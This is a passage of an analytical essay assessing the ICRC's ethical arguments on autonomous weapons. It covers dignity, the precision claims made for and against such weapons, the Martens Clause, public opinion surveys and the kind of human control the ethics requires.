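Some versions of the argument make the difficulty worse. Sharkey reports the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen's view that AWS violate dignity partly because their users face no physical risk and partly because certain Hellfire missiles burn their victims. Both points already apply to remote-controlled drones. The ICRC avoids this mistake by basing its dignity argument on deliberation, but it then has to accept that the wrong is a matter of degree, and that some uses of artillery are worse in this respect than a tightly confined AWS.

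### Whether the word marks out a wrong

Another group of critics doubts that "dignity" means anything definite enough to support a ban. Pop recommends that people stop using the word in the debate until they agree on its meaning. She thinks it serves to stir emotion or end conversations, which leaves it open to manipulation. Lim (2019) argues in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that opponents of AWS need independent evidence that the weapons threaten dignity, because asserting it assumes what they need to prove.

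The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher tried to give "dignity" a narrower meaning in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016). As Sharkey explains, Birnbacher objected to equating dignity with the whole of morality or ascribing it to the human species. He reserved it for individuals and connected it to a short list of basic rights, including the rights not to suffer severe humiliation, to have a minimum of freedom and quality of life, and not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends.

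With this list, Birnbacher reversed the ICRC's order of victims. He thought combatants' dignity was less likely to be at stake than civilians', because soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out, while civilians usually cannot leave. If only one side has a weapon that is unpredictable, inscrutable and poor at telling civilians from combatants, it could fill civilians with a dread severe enough to violate their dignity, as torture does. Sharkey adds that drones and remote-controlled missiles can cause such dread too. But Birnbacher denied that a machine's choice of target is demeaning in itself.

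Birnbacher's account is clearer than the ICRC's, but it excludes the case the ICRC cares about most. It also relies on a doubtful picture of soldiers, since a conscript may be no more able to leave than a civilian. Dread is also an effect of the weapons, so an army might reduce it by making them more reliable or keeping them away from towns, but the objection to process would remain.

Unequal exposure to the weapons is a separate concern. In August 2026 the ICRC's blog published *The machines must not choose who dies*, a guest post by Owuamanam, a Jesuit and humanitarian practitioner who has worked in the Global South. Owuamanam (2026) warned that automated force will fall hardest on those least able to build or resist it. This objection from justice is important if the prediction is correct. But it depends on who acquires the weapons and whom they attack, so it cannot show that letting machines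 select targets would be wrong in a war between equally equipped armies.

The word "dignity" can be useful even though it is vague. The Geneva Conventions prohibit "outrages upon personal dignity" without defining dignity, and courts have been able to apply the rule because people agree on clear cases, such as parading naked prisoners. But people disagree about whether autonomous weapons violate dignity, and a word without a settled meaning cannot resolve that disagreement.

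The ICRC's position is less vulnerable to this criticism than most, because the ICRC can state its claim without the word "dignity". It can say that an AWS may kill a soldier without anyone having considered whether to attack that soldier in those circumstances. That claim is specific enough to debate. But when the claim is put this way, dignity adds nothing to the agency argument except the idea that the soldier is the one wronged.

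### What a dead soldier gains

If a human operator would have killed the same soldier at the same moment with the same missile, it is hard to see what the soldier gains from having been chosen by a person. This objection directly challenges the dignity argument, because someone can grant that the process differs and still ask why the difference should matter to the victim.

Soldiers as a group benefit when humans are free not to fire, because some soldiers will live as a result. This is part of the answer, but it shows only that human selection is sometimes better for the target. It does not explain what is wrong with a machine firing when a human would have fired too.

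Sparrow tried to explain this in a 2016 article, which the ICRC cites in its footnote on dignity. He started from Thomas Nagel's idea that hostile acts should be aimed at the other person as a subject, someone who could recognise that the attitude behind the act is directed at them. On this view, people must maintain a relationship with those they attack, even in war. When soldiers ask whether someone is a combatant or a civilian, they acknowledge that this person might have a right not to be attacked. If an AWS selects the target, that relationship seems to be missing.

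Sparrow saw a difficulty with this. If an AWS is a tool, the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know who it will kill either, and someone who lays a mine may be attacking a person whose identity is not yet determined. If the necessary respect is possible with those weapons, it should be possible with an AWS.

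Sparrow therefore turned to what using the weapon expresses. His best example is the mutilation of corpses, which the laws of war forbid because it shows contempt for the enemy's humanity, even though the dead don't suffer. Whether an act shows contempt depends partly on shared social understandings, and he argued that most people already see sending a robot to kill as showing disrespect for human life.

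The example partly answers the objection, because if mutilating a corpse can wrong the dead, a wrong need not leave its victim worse off. But the rule on corpses is old and almost nobody disputes it, whereas attitudes to AWS are recent. On Sparrow's account, the weapons might stop being disrespectful if the public got used to them. He admitted that relying on convention makes the case against AWS much weaker than critics might like, though he still thought the case strong enough to justify a treaty.

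*Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in the online strategy journal The Strategy Bridge, argues without relying on public attitudes that if it is wrong to treat persons as mere means, it also seems wrong to put a mere means in a position to decide how to treat them. The essay notes that this would count against all use of autonomous systems.

The inference is also doubtful. The United States drafted men for Vietnam by a lottery of birthdays, which determined who might have to risk their lives. The lottery was a mere means, yet many people considered it fairer than letting officials choose. A supporter of the dignity argument can reply that a lottery is fair among people with equal claims, but people in the path of a weapon differ in ways that matter. For example, one may be running away while another aims a rifle. This is a good reply, but if the wrong lies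 in ignoring such facts about a person, the objection is weaker against a weapon that takes more of them into account.

The dignity argument identifies something that matters about how soldiers die, and none of the objections shows otherwise. But it does not show that the wrong is grave or unique to AWS. These limits matter when the alternative to using an AWS is more civilian deaths.

### The claim that AWS would spare civilians

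Arkin has long argued that robots could behave better in war than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its designers can let it take greater risks to confirm a target. It may have better sensors and combine information from many sources faster. Fear and anger will not affect it. He supports the comparison with evidence that some American soldiers behaved badly in Iraq. The ICRC cites a related claim, that AWS might improve compliance with the law, from a working paper the United States submitted to the CCW's group of experts on 10 November 2017.

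Sparrow accepts part of this. He thinks AWS could reliably distinguish military from civilian objects in limited settings such as anti-submarine warfare, where few civilian vessels could be mistaken for targets, and might even do better than people there. But he denies that doing better than soldiers is enough. He argues that nobody could justify negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. People can choose not to attack civilians, so the standard for them is perfect compliance, even if they seldom achieve it.

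This standard is fair for judging conduct, but it works poorly for choosing between weapons when every option will kill some civilians. If someone rejects the better weapon because it is imperfect, anyone it would have saved has a strong complaint against them.

Sparrow also discusses Brian Williams's argument that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that people who can choose only between two threats have not given meaningful consent to either. He is right about consent, but the civilians' preference is still evidence of which threat they find less dangerous, which is what the results-based argument is about.

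*Robots and Respect*, the reply to Sparrow's article, goes further. It concludes that sending AWS is compatible with respect, as people ordinarily understand it, if sending soldiers would be permissible and AWS could be expected to kill fewer civilians. On this view, reducing the danger to civilians is a way of respecting them, so respect for persons does not compete with good results.

Proponents also argue that AWS protect the soldiers of the side that uses them. The ICRC answered that remote-controlled weapons protect them too, so this protection is not a reason to automate targeting, except perhaps when an incoming missile or shell leaves people too little time to react.

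### The reply of 2018

In 2018 the ICRC responded to the precision claim by noting that supporters of armed drones had said the same about drones, and that precision depends on a weapon's design and use. A precise missile does not protect civilians if the information about the target is wrong, or if someone attacks civilians on purpose. The ICRC called the claim of reduced risk "contentious in the absence of supporting evidence". It also considered that claim "very much context-specific", whereas it described the loss of dignity as "more of a universal concern, independent of context".

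The ICRC's point about evidence was fair but only provisional. If tests and battlefield records showed that a particular AWS spared civilians, the point would no longer apply to that weapon.

The last step, which distinguishes process from results, is not enough to defeat the results-based argument, because a concern can arise in every context without being the weightiest concern in any of them. For example, people rightly break promises to save lives, even though breaking a promise is always a reason for some regret. The ICRC would have to show either that the wrong done to combatants outweighs the civilian deaths that an AWS would prevent, or that people may not commit that wrong even to prevent those deaths, and it argued for neither.

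One can also count results more widely than Arkin does. Sharkey borrows a distinction between narrow and wide consequences from the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini. Fewer casualties in an attack are a narrow consequence, while wide consequences include effects on peace and on the temptation to start wars. A weapon that halved civilian deaths per war would not reduce total civilian deaths if it also doubled the number of similar wars. The ICRC listed a related concern, that greater distance from the battlefield makes violence easier, but did not use it in its answer to the argument about precision. This concern is difficult to test, but so is the claim that autonomous weapons would reduce casualties in an attack.

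### The reply of 2021

The ICRC had earlier said only that the evidence was missing. By May 2021 it asserted that AWS "weaken precision and accuracy", because the user makes a more general decision and knows less about the eventual target, time and place. It also rejected the usual comparison between machines and humans. It argued that people use both autonomous and other weapons, so the proper comparison is between people who use other weapons against targets they choose and people who use AWS against targets they do not specifically choose. In its view, AWS worsen any difficulty people have in limiting the effects of their attacks.

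The new comparison is an improvement. IHL binds the people who use weapons, so it makes sense to ask which weapon helps them comply. The comparison also separates the benefits of autonomy from those of better technology. If a sensor can distinguish an ambulance from a troop carrier, an army can use it to inform an operator who chooses the target. The ICRC notes that limits on AWS would not prevent armies from using new technology for precision in this way. Many of the advantages that Arkin attributes to robots therefore do not require an AWS. Those that do, such as faster reactions and the ability to keep attacking when the enemy jams communications, are mainly military.

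But the comparison does not settle the question. The ICRC says that AWS make matters worse but cites no study for this, although in 2018 it criticised its opponents for lacking evidence. The claim is persuasive partly because "precision" has two meanings. It can mean how exactly the user specifies what the weapon will hit, and in this sense AWS are less precise by definition. Proponents use it to mean how reliably the weapon hits military targets and nothing else, and a definition cannot settle whether AWS are less precise in that sense.

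An example with invented figures shows how the length of an AWS's search could settle the dispute. Suppose remote operators attack 100 vehicles in a town and mistake 6 civilian ones for military ones. An AWS with better recognition makes only 3 such mistakes in 100 attacks. But it searches for a whole day, and it also hits 5 vehicles that troops were using when the commander activated it but that civilians have since taken back. It therefore hits 8 civilian vehicles, 2 more than the operators, and the ICRC is right. If the commander limits the search to ten minutes, the AWS may hit only 1 vehicle that has returned to civilian use. That would reduce its total to 4, and the proponents would be right.

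The 2021 reply is therefore strongest for weapons that search widely and for a long time, especially where the status of people and objects changes quickly. It is too broad as a statement about all AWS, because it is much weaker for a munition that attacks military radars in an empty desert, or for a gun that defends a ship against missiles, where using a slower weapon would not give a person time to choose the target.

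### Whether the second reply is still ethical

The 2021 reply is still an ethical argument, because concern for civilian deaths is an ethical concern. But it is an argument about results and does not depend on dignity. The ICRC frames those results as a matter of limiting the effects of attacks "in accordance with IHL". It still appeals to dignity elsewhere in the 2021 paper, but no longer does so to answer the claim about precision.

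The change makes the answer more useful in negotiations but also easier to overturn. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (December 2018) uses the ICRC's division between objections that depend on the limits of technology and those that do not, and observes that the former rest on assumptions that may not apply in the future. The 2021 reply also depends partly on the limits of technology. Uncertainty about what the weapon will hit comes from how every AWS works, but the amount of harm it causes depends on technology and conditions of use.

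*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article about how to argue for a ban, gives a further reason for caution about basing the case on harm to civilians. It argues that arguments from the principle of distinction are open to "technological fixes" and suggest that attacking combatants with AWS is acceptable as long as civilians remain unharmed. It recommends leading with the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. This would protect combatants, whom the 2021 reply on precision leaves out. It would also raise again the question the ICRC left open in 2018 of how much weight that principle has against civilian lives.

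Suppose reliable evidence showed that an AWS would kill two civilians in an operation where soldiers with the best alternative weapons would kill ten. The 2021 reply would fail for that operation. The 2018 reply would still apply, but following it would mean accepting eight more civilian deaths so that a human being selects which enemy soldiers to kill. The dignity argument as the ICRC has developed it is not strong enough to justify those extra deaths.

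Such a case is less likely given the 2021 comparison, because an army with sensors that good can usually let an operator use them to choose the targets. The hard cases are those where jamming cuts off the operator or events move too fast for a person to choose. Speed matters most in defence against missiles and shells, where the targets are objects and the dignity objection does not apply.

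## The Martens Clause and the public conscience

An ethical argument does not bind a state that rejects it. In 2018 the ICRC linked its claims about agency and dignity to international law through the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that mentions humanity and the public conscience. It wrote that there is "a requirement to connect" ethical considerations to legal assessments through this clause.

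### The clause and its wording

The clause takes its name from Friedrich Martens, a Russian lawyer and diplomat at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. States put it in the preamble to that year's Hague Convention on land warfare and kept it when they revised the convention in 1907. Versions of the clause also appear in the 1949 Geneva Conventions and the 1977 Additional Protocols. The ICRC regards it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined these treaties.

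Under the Martens Clause in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers "remain under the protection and authority of the principles of international law". These principles derive from established custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience".

The ICRC quotes this wording in a footnote but shortens it in the main text, where it writes that people remain under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. This leaves out custom and "principles of international law". In the full wording, humanity and conscience are sources of legal principles, which in turn protect people. The paraphrase makes it look as if humanity and conscience protect people directly, and on that reading less argument is needed to get from a moral objection to a legal one.

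The ICRC calls the clause "a safety net for humanity" because it stops states from assuming that whatever the treaties do not prohibit is allowed. It considers the clause especially relevant to new weapons, and cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court remarked that the clause had proved an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the Court did not derive a complete ban on nuclear weapons from the clause, and could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The clause is therefore unlikely to settle the status of AWS by itself.

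Critics and supporters also disagree about whether existing treaties already cover AWS. Human Rights Watch argued in *Heed the Call* (2018) that the clause applies because international law does not specifically address these weapons. A critic can reply that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already cover attacks with any weapon, as the ICRC itself insists. This reply works for strikes that hit civilians, but it is weaker for a soldier who is a lawful target, because no treaty rule deals expressly with whether a machine may select that soldier. Existing law offers least on the ICRC's objection about dignity, so the clause has most to add there.

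### What the clause can do for the argument

The ICRC notes a debate over whether the clause is a "legally-binding yardstick" for weapons or an ethical guideline, but does not take a side. Sparrow described the range of opinion in more detail in a post on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2017) before the report came out.

Human rights organisations have often preferred a broad reading of the clause that treats humanity and public conscience as independent sources of law. If that reading is right, and the public conscience forbids machines to select people as targets, anti-personnel AWS are already illegal, even without a treaty banning them. The ICRC's ethical case would then become a legal case. But the ICRC would have to prove what the public conscience dictates, to a standard high enough to outlaw a weapon that powerful states are developing. The ICRC does not attempt this in its 2018 report, or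 claim there that the clause makes AWS unlawful.

On a more moderate reading, the clause helps lawyers interpret existing rules but cannot by itself support a specific prohibition. This reading would help the agency argument, because a lawyer could use the clause to argue that nobody decides on an attack, in the sense of Additional Protocol I, without considering the circumstances in which the strike will take place. It would add little to the dignity argument, because there is no unclear rule on selecting lawful targets that the clause could clarify.

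Powerful states have tended to prefer a narrow reading, in which the clause only confirms that customary law continues to apply. Under that reading, public revulsion at autonomous weapons would have no legal effect unless it changed what states do and accept as law. Sparrow objects that the clause seems to list public conscience as a source of law in addition to custom, which would make little sense if the two were the same.

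If the clause is only an ethical guideline, it gives states a reason to make new law but does not oblige them to. The ICRC's main recommendation is consistent with this reading, because in 2018 it asked states to set limits and did not declare the weapons illegal. It could therefore leave open the dispute over how to read the clause. However, on this reading the clause adds very little, since states can negotiate limits for ethical reasons without it. The ICRC's claim of a "requirement" to connect ethics with legal assessments also depends on one of the stronger readings.

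### Whether earlier bans came from ethics or from injuries

The ICRC relies more on history than on legal doctrine. It argues that, whatever the Martens Clause's legal status, concerns about humanity and public conscience have led states to negotiate treaties on particular weapons.

The ICRC gives four main examples of weapons condemned on moral grounds. In its 1918 appeal against poison gas, it condemned "barbaric weapons" and an "appalling method of waging war". It invoked the "conscience of humanity" against lasers designed to blind, and called their 1995 ban a "victory of civilization over barbarity". It expressed similar revulsion at anti-personnel mines before they were banned in 1997, and later used that ban as a model. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and declared in its preamble that using these weapons would be "abhorrent to the principles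 of humanity and the dictates of public conscience".

These quotations show that people used moral language when they argued for bans, but not that the language persuaded anyone. The ICRC attributes much of the campaigners' success to evidence, including injury data collected by people who treated victims and testimony from survivors. In the debate on blinding lasers, military officers worried about the risk to their own soldiers, and the ICRC calls their contribution critical. Self-interest as well as conscience may therefore have helped bring about that ban.

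Hospital records can show how many children lost a leg to mines, but someone still has to make the moral judgement that the military value of mines does not justify those injuries. The ICRC is therefore right that ethics underlies these treaties. However, as the ICRC acknowledged in its blog post, most earlier restrictions focus on a weapon's effects, which poses a difficulty for the dignity argument.

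The ban on blinding lasers is the closest parallel in one respect, because states agreed on it before armies had used the weapons widely. But they foresaw a physical injury, permanent blindness. The ancient rule against poison, which the report mentions only in passing, may be a better precedent for an objection to process, since people condemned poisoning partly because it was treacherous. Overall, the precedents give more support to the argument that AWS will harm civilians than to the argument from dignity.

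Some evidence suggests that the public objects to certain weapons for reasons beyond their effects. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) describes an experiment in which Americans judged military strikes that varied at random in expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon. The number of casualties influenced their judgments most, but the type of weapon also mattered independently. This makes it more plausible that people could reject AWS on principle, although it also suggests that they care more about civilian deaths.

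### The surveys in the 2018 report

In its executive summary, the ICRC treats opinion polls as "a potential marker of the public conscience" and concludes that they suggest general opposition to AWS. Later in the report, however, it cautions that public opinion "does not necessarily equal public conscience" and that respondents may have different ideas of what an AWS is. It gives results from four surveys, including one that Moon worked on and one by Verdiesen.

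In 2011 Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos asked about remote-controlled drones as well as AWS. They found 81% against AWS and 10% in favour, compared with 53% against drones and 35% in favour. The comparison helps separate opposition to autonomy from opposition to weapons or robots in general. The gap in opposition of 28 percentage points is a rough measure of how much autonomy adds, but most of the opposition to AWS in this survey might have existed without autonomy.

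Survey respondents who opposed the weapons had three main reasons. They wanted humans to remain responsible and accountable, doubted that the technology would spare civilians, and thought that humans should always make life-or-death decisions. The doubts about the technology could disappear if the weapons improved, while the other two reasons are close to the ICRC's own arguments.

A 2015 Open Roboethics Initiative survey of 1,000 people from 49 countries found that 67% wanted to ban all types of AWS and 85% opposed using them for offensive purposes. When asked which weapons they would prefer their own military to use, 71% chose remote-controlled ones, and 60% did so when asked which they would rather be attacked by. The question about being attacked comes close to testing the dignity argument, because it puts respondents in the position of the victim. However, some may have thought a human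 operator would be more likely to spare them. The sample is also thin, averaging about 20 people per country.

The largest survey the report cites is a January 2017 poll by the market research company Ipsos, published as *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. It surveyed 11,500 adults and found 56% against AWS and 24% in favour. The ICRC says the poll covered 25 countries, but Ipsos lists 24 in its results and Human Rights Watch later counted 23. Opposition ranged from 69% in Russia to 31% in India, with 67% in Peru, 45% in the United States and 36% in China. Support also differed by sex, especially in the United States, where 45% of men and 23% of women were in favour.

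India and China contain more than a third of the world's population, and opponents of AWS were a minority in both. An international average can therefore hide a lot of disagreement. If the public conscience means the conscience of all humanity, this poll does not show that it had condemned AWS.

Verdiesen's 2017 study compared reactions to AWS and remote-controlled drones among the American public and among civilian and military staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence. The Dutch staff had less trust and confidence in AWS and supported their actions less, but considered them equally "fair". Concern about human dignity was among the main objections to AWS even when both weapons produced the same consequences. Comparing weapons with the same consequences is the right way to test the dignity argument, because it separates the process from the results. The judgement of equal fairness is harder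 to interpret, since people who believed that AWS wrong their victims might be expected to find them less fair.

The ICRC emphasised that the American public and the Dutch staff were similarly concerned about dignity, and suggested that this might be common ground between civilians and soldiers. But the groups differed in nationality as well as occupation, so the study cannot isolate the effect of military service. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) fits the ICRC's suggestion better. It reported that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military were more strongly opposed than the general public, and that opposition was highest among active-duty troops.

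### Polls since the report

More recent surveys suggest that the claim of general opposition is too simple. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a survey that Ipsos carried out in January 2026 among 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

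That last system received the lowest rating in every country, as the ICRC might have expected. But its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Elsewhere people were, on average, neutral or mildly accepting. Jungherr and colleagues point out that the question described a defensive system, and they expect an offensive weapon to meet more resistance. The question also does not specify whether the "enemy units" are soldiers or unoccupied vehicles.

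Jungherr and colleagues separately measured moral opposition to lethal autonomy, for example by asking whether machines should ever make decisions about life and death without human control. They then calculated how strongly each attitude predicted support, holding the others constant. Moral opposition was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together (standardised coefficient −0.02), but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system (−0.17). Believing that AI benefits society predicted support for that system much more strongly (0.74). The moral objection is therefore real and applies mainly to the weapons that concern the ICRC, but for most people it competes with their general view of AI.

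American polls in early 2026 that asked about human control as a principle found large majorities in favour. Rocco reports in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgement. The advocacy group behind this poll, Americans for Responsible Innovation, also published the *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), which shows that 66% definitely or probably wanted safeguards against both domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Because a single question covered both, the result doesn't show how many respondents were thinking mainly about surveillance.

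The think tank ITIF, in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), found that 79% of respondents wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. It also found that 75% thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, and that 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them. Some people who want a human to make the final decision may therefore be judging present technology, and that judgement could change.

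Gallup asked a less abstract question in 2025 and found more division, with 48% of Americans opposed to developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% in favour. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked people to imagine that other countries developed them first. Axios noted in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) that American defence officials present AI competition in much the same way.

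Ipsos repeated its international poll twice for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a ban. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents* (2019) reports the December 2018 survey of 18,795 adults in 26 countries. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports the survey of 20,505 adults in 28 countries, conducted between November 2020 and January 2021. The table shows the percentage of respondents opposed to AWS in several of the states most active in developing them, using figures published by the Campaign.

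| | January 2017 | December 2018 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries surveyed | 56 | 61 | 61 |
| China | 36 | 60 | 53 |
| Russia | 69 | 59 | 58 |
| United States | 45 | 52 | 55 |

The averages are stable, but some national figures are not. Opposition in China rose by 24 percentage points in two years, far more than random error would explain. A change in wording may account for part of the rise. Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign at the time, said that Ipsos had slightly revised the question. Ipsos also warned that its samples in ten countries, including China, India and Russia, were more affluent and connected than the general population. India remained an exception in 2020–21, when, according to The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong*, it was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents.

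In the 2018 poll, 66% of opponents said that AWS would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% said that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45% were worried about technical failures. Only 21% thought they would be illegal. *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) reported similar results for 2020–21. The moral objection is therefore widespread, and many opponents do not base it on the law. But Ipsos put this question only to opponents, who made up 61% of respondents in 2018, so a minority of all respondents, about 40%, gave the moral reason on which the ICRC's argument relies.

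### Experiments on what changes people's minds

A poll records answers to one wording of a question. In a survey experiment, researchers give different information to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers, which shows what the answers depend on.

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran such an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal*. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, they varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong targets, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk changed support in a similar way in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Respondents in China were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries.

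*Algorithmic Aversion?*, an earlier experiment with a large American sample, compared three possible sources of opposition to AWS: accidents, gaps in responsibility and the indignity of automated killing. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that AWS made more errors than weapons under human control. Evidence that concern about dignity affected attitudes was limited, and telling people that commanders would be responsible did not noticeably reassure them.

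These results suggest that better technology would win over part of the public, which is awkward for the ICRC because the objections it considers most important do not depend on technology. But the results do not show that dignity is unimportant to people. An experiment measures how much a piece of information changes people's views. Someone who already firmly believes that machines should not choose whom to kill may learn nothing new from a paragraph about dignity, and so may not react to it.

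The earliest experiment of this kind, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016), tested how Americans' attitudes changed with context. Respondents became more supportive of developing AWS when they learned that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that people should be modest about claims that the public rejects a technology it hardly knows. The ICRC lists the article in a footnote among other surveys but does not discuss its findings, although they bear directly on whether polls reveal a public conscience.

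Carpenter criticised Horowitz's experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, arguing that the conditions he had chosen biased it in favour of the weapons. Her own 2013 survey, run to test Human Rights Watch's claim that AWS offend the public conscience, had found that most Americans opposed them. Horowitz rejected the charge of bias on the same blog, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). He argued that asking about AWS without any context mixes up people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons, and that many people have no settled opinion to report.

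Researchers disagree partly about which questions reveal a moral attitude. *How to Engage the Public* (2015), which discusses the Open Roboethics poll, warns that asking about specific applications can bias the results, because the answers may not reflect what people think about autonomy in general. Horowitz has nearly the opposite worry, that people's answers to general questions change as soon as they consider a concrete situation.

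Both are right about the method they criticise, and the effect of context does not prove that people lack a moral objection. People can think that something is wrong and still accept it when the alternative seems worse. For example, many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare reserved the right to retaliate in kind, yet few would conclude that these states had no objection to gas. But the Martens Clause refers to "dictates", and an objection that many people drop when a rival acquires the weapon is weaker than a dictate. The experiments support the view that the public dislikes AWS and would accept limits that apply to everyone, but not the view that the public thinks using them is wrong whatever the enemy does.

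### Public opinion and public conscience

In his post on the ICRC's blog, Sparrow argued that polls cannot establish the dictates of public conscience even if most respondents oppose AWS. Nobody can reliably find out what a majority of the world's people think. Answers depend on wording, and few people know enough about the weapons. Opinion can also change quickly, which would leave the law uncertain at any given moment. In China, for example, opinion swung between the Ipsos polls of 2017 and 2018.

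He did not think experts could settle the matter instead. Those who know most about new weapons tend to be citizens of the powerful countries developing them and are often close to the military.

Sparrow therefore distinguished "the conscience of the public", which is a sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", which is what people conclude after open and inclusive debate. He took this idea from theories of deliberative democracy. To persuade others, people have to offer reasons that others can accept, which tends to turn them away from narrow self-interest. The more perspectives the debate includes, the more likely its outcome is to be supported by reason rather than by a coalition of interests. Sparrow did not claim that such a debate had already condemned AWS.

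This is a better account of public conscience than counting survey answers. It explains why the reasons people give matter more than the percentages, and it gives some weight to the ICRC's practice of bringing experts, states and the public into the discussion. But it does not explain how to tell when the debate has reached a conclusion. Human Rights Watch reported that most states at the November 2018 CCW meeting wanted to begin negotiating a treaty, and that Russia used the consensus rule to prevent it. The United States, Israel and South Korea also opposed a new treaty. One could conclude that the public conscience was settled and a few governments had obstructed it, or that the debate was still unresolved.

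Sparrow's account leaves open whether the public conscience requires everyone to agree or only a majority. If everyone must agree, it will forbid almost nothing that a powerful state wants. If a majority is enough, the method again partly consists of counting opinions, although better-informed ones. This ambiguity is a serious problem if the clause is a binding test, because a court would need to know when the test had been met. It matters much less if the clause is an ethical guideline, because a government can be persuaded by the reasons before the debate is over.

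### The clause disappears in 2021

The ICRC did not mention the Martens Clause or the "public conscience" in its position of May 2021 or the background paper published with it. The background paper still uses some of the clause's language. It states that autonomous weapons raise concerns under "the principles of humanity", and that states, scientists, philosophers and "the public at large" share the view that humans must not delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. It cites no survey as evidence of the public's view.

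The omission fits the ICRC's new aim of persuading states to adopt binding rules, since a treaty would turn an ethical objection into law whatever the status of the Martens Clause. The ICRC also avoided defending a disputed reading of the clause, or polls whose results depended on the question asked. But it gave up the argument that the public conscience might already restrict AWS without a new treaty. Its 2025 legal paper also omits the clause.

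## What kind of human control the ethics requires

To write rules, states that accept the ICRC's ethical case still need to know how much control people must keep over a weapon. In 2018 the ICRC proposed that control is adequate, whether states call it "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate", if it preserves human agency and upholds moral responsibility. This requires a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the consequences of using the weapon in a specific attack.

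### The connection test

The wording rules out some easy claims of control. The intent must be the user's, so an engineer's careful programming years earlier is not enough. That intent must connect with the consequences, so a commander cannot simply point out that the weapon worked as designed. The test also applies to a specific attack, so a good reason for the whole campaign does not satisfy it.

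The ICRC's definition of adequate control leaves out dignity. Its reasoning implies that control that preserves human agency also protects dignity. If so, an army that kept close enough control could use an autonomous weapon against people without violating anyone's dignity. The ICRC seems unwilling to accept this, because it adds that its concerns about agency, responsibility and dignity together might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons entirely. It uses dignity as a reason to exclude human targets regardless of the level of control, but in 2018 it did not explain why very tight control would not address the concern about dignity.

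### One munition on two missions

The ICRC says that a ten-minute flight involves much less uncertainty than loitering for two days. Suppose, for example, that a loitering munition attacks one type of military radar, which it recognises by its signal. The enemy carries this radar on patrol boats and trucks, each with a crew of four.

On its first mission, the munition flies for ten minutes over a few square kilometres of open sea, where an aircraft has just found two enemy boats and no other vessels. On its second, it circles over a town for two days with the same target profile.

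| What the user knows at activation | Ten minutes over open sea | Two days over a town |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | This type of radar | This type of radar |
| Which one | One of two boats | Any truck that switches its radar on |
| Where | Within a few square kilometres | Somewhere in the town |
| When | Within ten minutes | At some point in two days |
| Who will be nearby | The crew, and almost certainly nobody else | Unknown, since the truck may park beside a clinic |
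| What may change before the strike | Very little | The crew may surrender, or friendly troops may capture the truck |

At sea, the commander can say why both boats were worth attacking, and those reasons will almost certainly still apply when the munition strikes. But the commander who sends a weapon over the town can say only why radars of this type are worth attacking in general, which by the second day may no longer justify hitting a particular truck in a particular street.

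Both missions still raise some ethical concerns. The commander does not choose which crew will die, and the munition attacks when it detects the signal, even if a person who could see the crew would have held fire. These concerns are serious over the town but slight at sea, where attacking either of two known boats is close to attacking a "group of targets", which the ICRC accepts as a specific enough choice with ordinary weapons.

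### What each limit protects

The ICRC suggests limits on an autonomous weapon's tasks and targets, where it is used, how far it moves and how long it operates. It also wants to require that the weapon be predictable and reliable, and that people supervise it and be able to intervene and deactivate it. These limits address different ethical concerns, so a strict limit of one kind does not always make up for the absence of another.

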